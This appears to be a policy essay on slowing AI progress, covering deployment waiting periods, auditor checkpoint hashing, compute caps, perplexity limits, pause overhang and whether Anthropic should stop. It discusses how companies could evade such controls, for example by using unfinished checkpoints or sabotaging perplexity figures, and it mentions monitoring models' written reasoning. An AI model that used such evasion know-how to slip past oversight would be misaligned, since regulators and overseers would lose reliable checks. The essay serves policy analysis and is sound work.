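If the new model would make research 10% faster, a 60-day wait costs the company about 5 days. If it would double the speed of research, the wait costs 30 days, and if it would make research eight times as fast, about 52 days. A waiting period is therefore cheap for an ordinary model and expensive for a large jump, without anyone having to predict which is coming. (An eightfold gain in task length need not make research eight times as fast, so these figures do not apply directly to JUMP.)

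The losses add up over several models. In Christiano's runaway loop, each doubling of research speed takes half as long as the last. Suppose that at month 0 of such a loop, the company already uses a model that doubles research speed, and that it must wait two months before using each later model for research.

| Trained model can multiply research speed by | Month trained, no wait | Month trained, two-month wait | Delay |
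|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | none |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 1 month |
| 16 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 2 months |
| 32 | 11.25 | 14 | 2.75 months |
| 64 | about 11.6 | 15 | about 3.4 months |

After training the 4-times model at month 6, the company works for two more months at twice the no-AI speed and finishes a third of the work on the next model. It does the rest at the higher speed and finishes one month later than it would have without the wait. By the last row, a two-month wait has delayed the company by more than three months. The loop also no longer runs away before month 12, because the speed of research can depend only on models that are at least two months old. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that absorbs neutrons to keep the reaction from running away.

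#### How much delay to expect

Two analyses add the waiting period to the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI speeding up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives results for full automation of AI research and for automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence.

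| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from Amodei's longer wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) | Gould and Bostock |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure the delay to different milestones. A company has to build more models to reach a later milestone, so it goes through more waiting periods. Gould and Bostock also modelled a wait of exactly 60 days, while Lifland's range covers waits of 60 to 90 days. The estimates are consistent, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the model is right.

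Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he calls their assumptions generous. The simulated rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's would cover only significantly stronger models. A company could reduce the delay under Amodei's rule by using a series of improvements that are each too small to be covered.

The choice of forecasting model affects the timeline more than the length of the wait does. The forum post *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one assumption about how quickly AI gets better at judging whether an experiment measures something of real value. People find this judgment hard to check, so AI may learn it more slowly than skills with clear scores. If AI learns it at a sixth of the usual rate, the automation of nearly all white-collar work moves from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month delay is about five times the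 delay that Gould and Bostock get from a 60-day wait.

Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's proposals would not add the year or two that he says would help. In their results, each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day wait and 2.1 under the 60-day wait. If this ratio keeps falling as waits get longer, a year's delay would need a wait of at least six months. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting only models trained at least nine months ago help with AI research.

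#### What the wait does in the three cases

A two-month wait gives testers two months with every model, but its effect on research depends on how much stronger each model is than the last. In STEADY, the company uses a model half as strong as its newest one for two months, then uses the newest for two months before the next arrives. In JUMP, it keeps using the 2-hour model until month 10 while it tests the 16-hour one. The company has no intermediate models to learn from, but the wait prevents the surprising model from helping to design its successor before anyone has studied it.

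In FAST BUT EVEN, the company trains new models faster than old ones complete the waiting period. At month 4 it has the 16-hour model, but the strongest model it may use for research is the 4-hour one. If AI is doing much of the research, this restriction will slow progress. If the fast pace comes from something else, such as more chips, testers will face a growing queue of models.

#### An auditor and a fingerprint

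A company could get around a simple waiting period by using unfinished versions of a model or by disputing when training ended. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule to address both problems. During training, the company would regularly save a checkpoint and send an auditor its *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. The company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some failures, such as those of large groups of agents or models with long memories, take longer to find.

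The rule covers a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. An abrupt jump triggers the rule immediately, and small improvements trigger it once they add up, because the company has to compare each checkpoint with the last model that waited, not the previous checkpoint. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early to respond to a particular incident.

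Blocking all internal use is stricter than Amodei's proposal, which restricts only research into stronger capabilities. It is also easier to check. An engineer who asks a new model to speed up some code may be improving a product, a safety test and the next training run, and an auditor would struggle to decide whether that counts as capabilities research. But the stricter rule also prevents safety researchers from using the best model for other work.

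Patel would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. This rule would stop a company from keeping a much stronger model to itself for research. The public version could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that competitors would not gain from it. In JUMP, with a two-month staged release first, the 16-hour model could start research work at month 13. However, companies might rush the public release to start the 90 days sooner. Patel thinks they should still take time to build safeguards, so the rule would also need a minimum standard for release.

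### Caps on research compute

A compute cap limits the computing power a company may use for AI research, including experiments. It addresses a weakness of rules about individual models, which let a company keep making discoveries while it holds a model back.

How much a cap slows research depends on whether extra AI labour can make up for the missing chips. Suppose a regulator cuts a company's research compute to a quarter of its earlier level. The table shows the range of possible research speeds after the cut, compared with the speed before it, using Davidson's formula with equal weight on labour and compute.

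| AI and human labour | Pace at ρ = 0 | Pace at ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 times | 0.44 times |
| 10 times as much | 1.6 times | 0.75 times |
| 100 times as much | 5 times | 0.91 times |

If the left-hand figures are correct, better AI researchers will eventually bring research back to its old pace despite a fixed cap. Under the right-hand figures, research never regains that pace, however much labour the company adds. It is therefore important for the cap to include the chips that run the AI researchers, so that it limits labour too.

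If a cap halved the pace of research from month 0, capability in STEADY would double every eight months, and the 16-hour model would arrive at month 32 instead of 16. In FAST BUT EVEN, it would arrive at month 8 instead of 4. In both cases, the company would have twice as long with each intermediate model. In JUMP, the 16-hour model might arrive at month 16 instead of 8, but it would still directly follow the 2-hour model. If the jump came from an idea that needed only small experiments, the cap might hardly delay it.

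A cap on the size of a single training run would be easier to get around than a cap on all research compute. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator known as Tenobrus, who argues that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If so, a company could train a much stronger model while staying within the cap on a single run. A cap on all research compute would at least slow the search for those efficiencies.

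### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on a shared capability limit instead, based on perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and other measurements. Companies would commit to staying within the limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring the reasoning that models write down. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

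Perplexity has an advantage when progress is abrupt, because a company can measure it throughout pretraining. If perplexity fell unexpectedly fast, the company could stop the run partway through instead of discovering the jump in the finished model. Perplexity is also one of the few measures that do not saturate as ordinary tests do.

But companies can't compare their raw figures. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), the objection is that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total log-loss of 700. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, the results are:

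700 / 1,000 = 0.70

700 / 1,400 = 0.50

The second model would appear to be far beyond a limit of 0.68, although it is no better at predicting the passage. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Defenders of the proposal replied that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not proposed an exact rule. This seems fair, but the companies would also need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

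Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on that post, thinks a company could easily make its perplexity worse without losing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that such sabotage would be simple, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game. An auditor with access to the training process might catch the sabotage, while someone who saw only the final perplexity figure probably would not.

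The hardest problem is that models keep improving after pretraining, as OpenAI's o3 did. Ivanov estimates that open-weight models improve 52% as fast as usual even at a fixed perplexity. If task length behaved the same way, the limit would lengthen its doubling time from 4 months to 7.7 in STEADY and from 1 month to 1.9 in FAST BUT EVEN, so progress would slow by about half but would not stop at a safe level. A jump that came from reinforcement learning could pass the limit unnoticed. A limit therefore needs measures of finished models too, even though these are harder to take during training.

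Suppose the limit is instead set directly on task length, at 8 hours. In STEADY, the company would see the limit approaching for a year before reaching it at month 12. In FAST BUT EVEN, it would have only three months, and if the new monitoring methods took a year to develop, it would face months of pressure to raise the limit early. In JUMP, the company would go from 2 hours to 16, straight past the limit. The model would then already exist, and the limit could only restrict what the company did with it.

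On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made capability limits part of the company's public position. A commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026) quotes its two principles: that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as human capabilities grew, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

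Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. That goes a little too far, since a threshold with a real test could hold a company back for years. But a limit that the company can raise whenever it feels more confident will not constrain it much. The proposal would be far stronger with a number, a milestone and an outside body to decide when companies had reached the milestone.

### Compute caps or proof of safety

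Amodei is open to both a cap on research compute and a rule that blocks new models until they have matching safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he is more enthusiastic about the rule, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A careful company can go ahead sooner than a careless one under the rule, whereas under a compute cap both can move equally fast if they have the same chips.

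Lifland prefers compute caps and cites Westover's argument against relying on safety cases now. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block training, internal use and release. He expects many problems with this but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

Stein-Perlman objects that when a rule blocks only the training of stronger models, companies keep making discoveries they can use later. If another country stole those discoveries, the government would probably abandon the slowdown, and AI would then advance quickly. He ranks compute caps first and waiting periods second.

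The incentive argument is strong only if regulators can tell good safety work from persuasive paperwork. For now, a cap seems the better way to slow ordinary progress because it doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is safe. But a cap will let through a dangerous model that needed few chips, so a government worried about abrupt progress would also need the power to stop a particular model, even on imperfect grounds.

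### Pauses and overhang

A pause in training can make the next jump larger, because chips and research ideas pile up while it lasts. This stored-up progress is called an *overhang*:

step after the pause = 2^(share of progress stored up × length of pause / doubling time)

Suppose a company has a 2-hour model and stops training stronger ones for twelve months. The table shows the first model it could build afterwards.

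| Share of normal progress stored up | Doubling every 4 months, as in STEADY | Doubling every month, as in FAST BUT EVEN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| A quarter | 3.4 hours | 16 hours |
| Half | 5.7 hours | 128 hours |
| All | 16 hours | 8,192 hours |

If all the progress made during a year's pause is stored up, STEADY turns into JUMP, with an eightfold step from one model to the next. At the faster pace, storing up only a quarter of the progress has the same effect. In JUMP, a pause starting at month 4 would delay the 16-hour model but might not make the step smaller. If researchers still made the discovery during the pause, and the length of task that models could manage then doubled every four months, the first model after the pause could manage 64-hour tasks.

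The bottom right-hand figure is almost certainly too high. If AI does most of the research that produces such fast progress, a pause that keeps AI from getting stronger will also keep the research from speeding up.

#### Evidence on overhang

OpenAI's pretraining record somewhat supports the overhang argument. If gw is right that the company applied two years of delayed research at once, stored-up ideas produced much of the sudden fall in perplexity in 2026. But OpenAI had not paused its research, so this is weak evidence of how many ideas people would have during a real pause.

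A pause might also prevent much of the progress that is supposed to build up during it. Researchers often test ideas on small models first, and according to ronbodkin, only part of the gain carries over at full scale. If researchers could not run large experiments, they would probably end the pause with a long list of ideas, many of which did not work.

A pause could also reduce investment. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives much of AI's rapid progress, and that a pause would probably frighten investors and bring an AI winter, a long period of low funding. Companies might then resume development more slowly than before. The post presents this as an argument against pausing, on the view that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk. But if the prediction is right, it is also a reason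 to worry less about a jump in capabilities after a pause.

The companies' pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to settle the question. A longer pause would provide good evidence if companies recorded before resuming how strong they expected the first new model to be.

A government could reduce the overhang by restricting research compute during the pause, as well as training runs. It could also have companies resume in steps. In STEADY, a company that had stored up enough progress for a 16-hour model could build a 4-hour one first and then an 8-hour one, and study each before continuing. This would take discipline, especially if competitors were resuming at the same time. The auditor proposal avoids the problem by letting training continue during the wait. annawang argues that blocking training would create an overhang and encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

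#### Anthropic's six-week delay

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also called it a training delay, but Johnson reported that Anthropic had paused the release of its latest model for six weeks. The confusion may come from two other delays that Amodei mentions, one to the release of new models and one to the full internal use of a model.

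Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's simulation, however, the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities has a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research, so its staff could keep improving their methods and use them when the run began. The company therefore makes up nearly all of the 42 lost days in the simulation, which is a small-scale example of overhang.

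The delay could still have been useful despite the small figure. If Anthropic spent the six weeks protecting the weights, the next model will be harder to steal, which matters even if it arrives only days later than it would have. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs and would use the chips for post-training. Outsiders can't tell, but the evaluators now working inside the company could find out and report it.

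### Whether to stop, and who should stop first

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz doubts that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks of superintelligence to an acceptable level, and notes that Anthropic's effort to lead also encourages others to race.

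The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the project's July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

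These positions depend more on how hard alignment is than on whether progress is smooth. If companies need only another year or two of work on today's models, Amodei's approach could be enough, provided they get that time. If they need ten years, waiting periods of a few months are far too short in any of the three cases. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, who made the best-known case for smooth progress, now also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

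Häggström argues that Anthropic should stop even if nobody else does. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point of no return, a 14-day wait for each would delay it by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that no progress happens during the waits, but research would continue with older models, so Gould and Bostock's estimate is lower, at 37 days.

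The argument against stopping alone is that less careful companies would take the lead. The commenter RogerDearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym's post, gives an example in which Anthropic believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it gets there first and 60% if a competitor does. Stopping then looks like a bad bet. But Häggström's side also hopes that stopping would raise awareness and persuade others to follow. If a general halt raised the chance of a good outcome to 95%, the company should stop whenever the chance of others following is high enough:

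60% + 35% × chance that others follow > 80%

On these invented figures, that chance has to be above about 57%. If Anthropic thought it was only slightly safer than its competitors, at 65% instead of 80%, a chance above about 14% would be enough. A company that is confident in its own safety work will therefore find it much harder to justify stopping, and outsiders can't easily check that confidence.

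A company could also stop for a limited time and see what its competitors do. It would fall much further behind in FAST BUT EVEN than in STEADY, so it would give up much less by trying this before progress speeds up.
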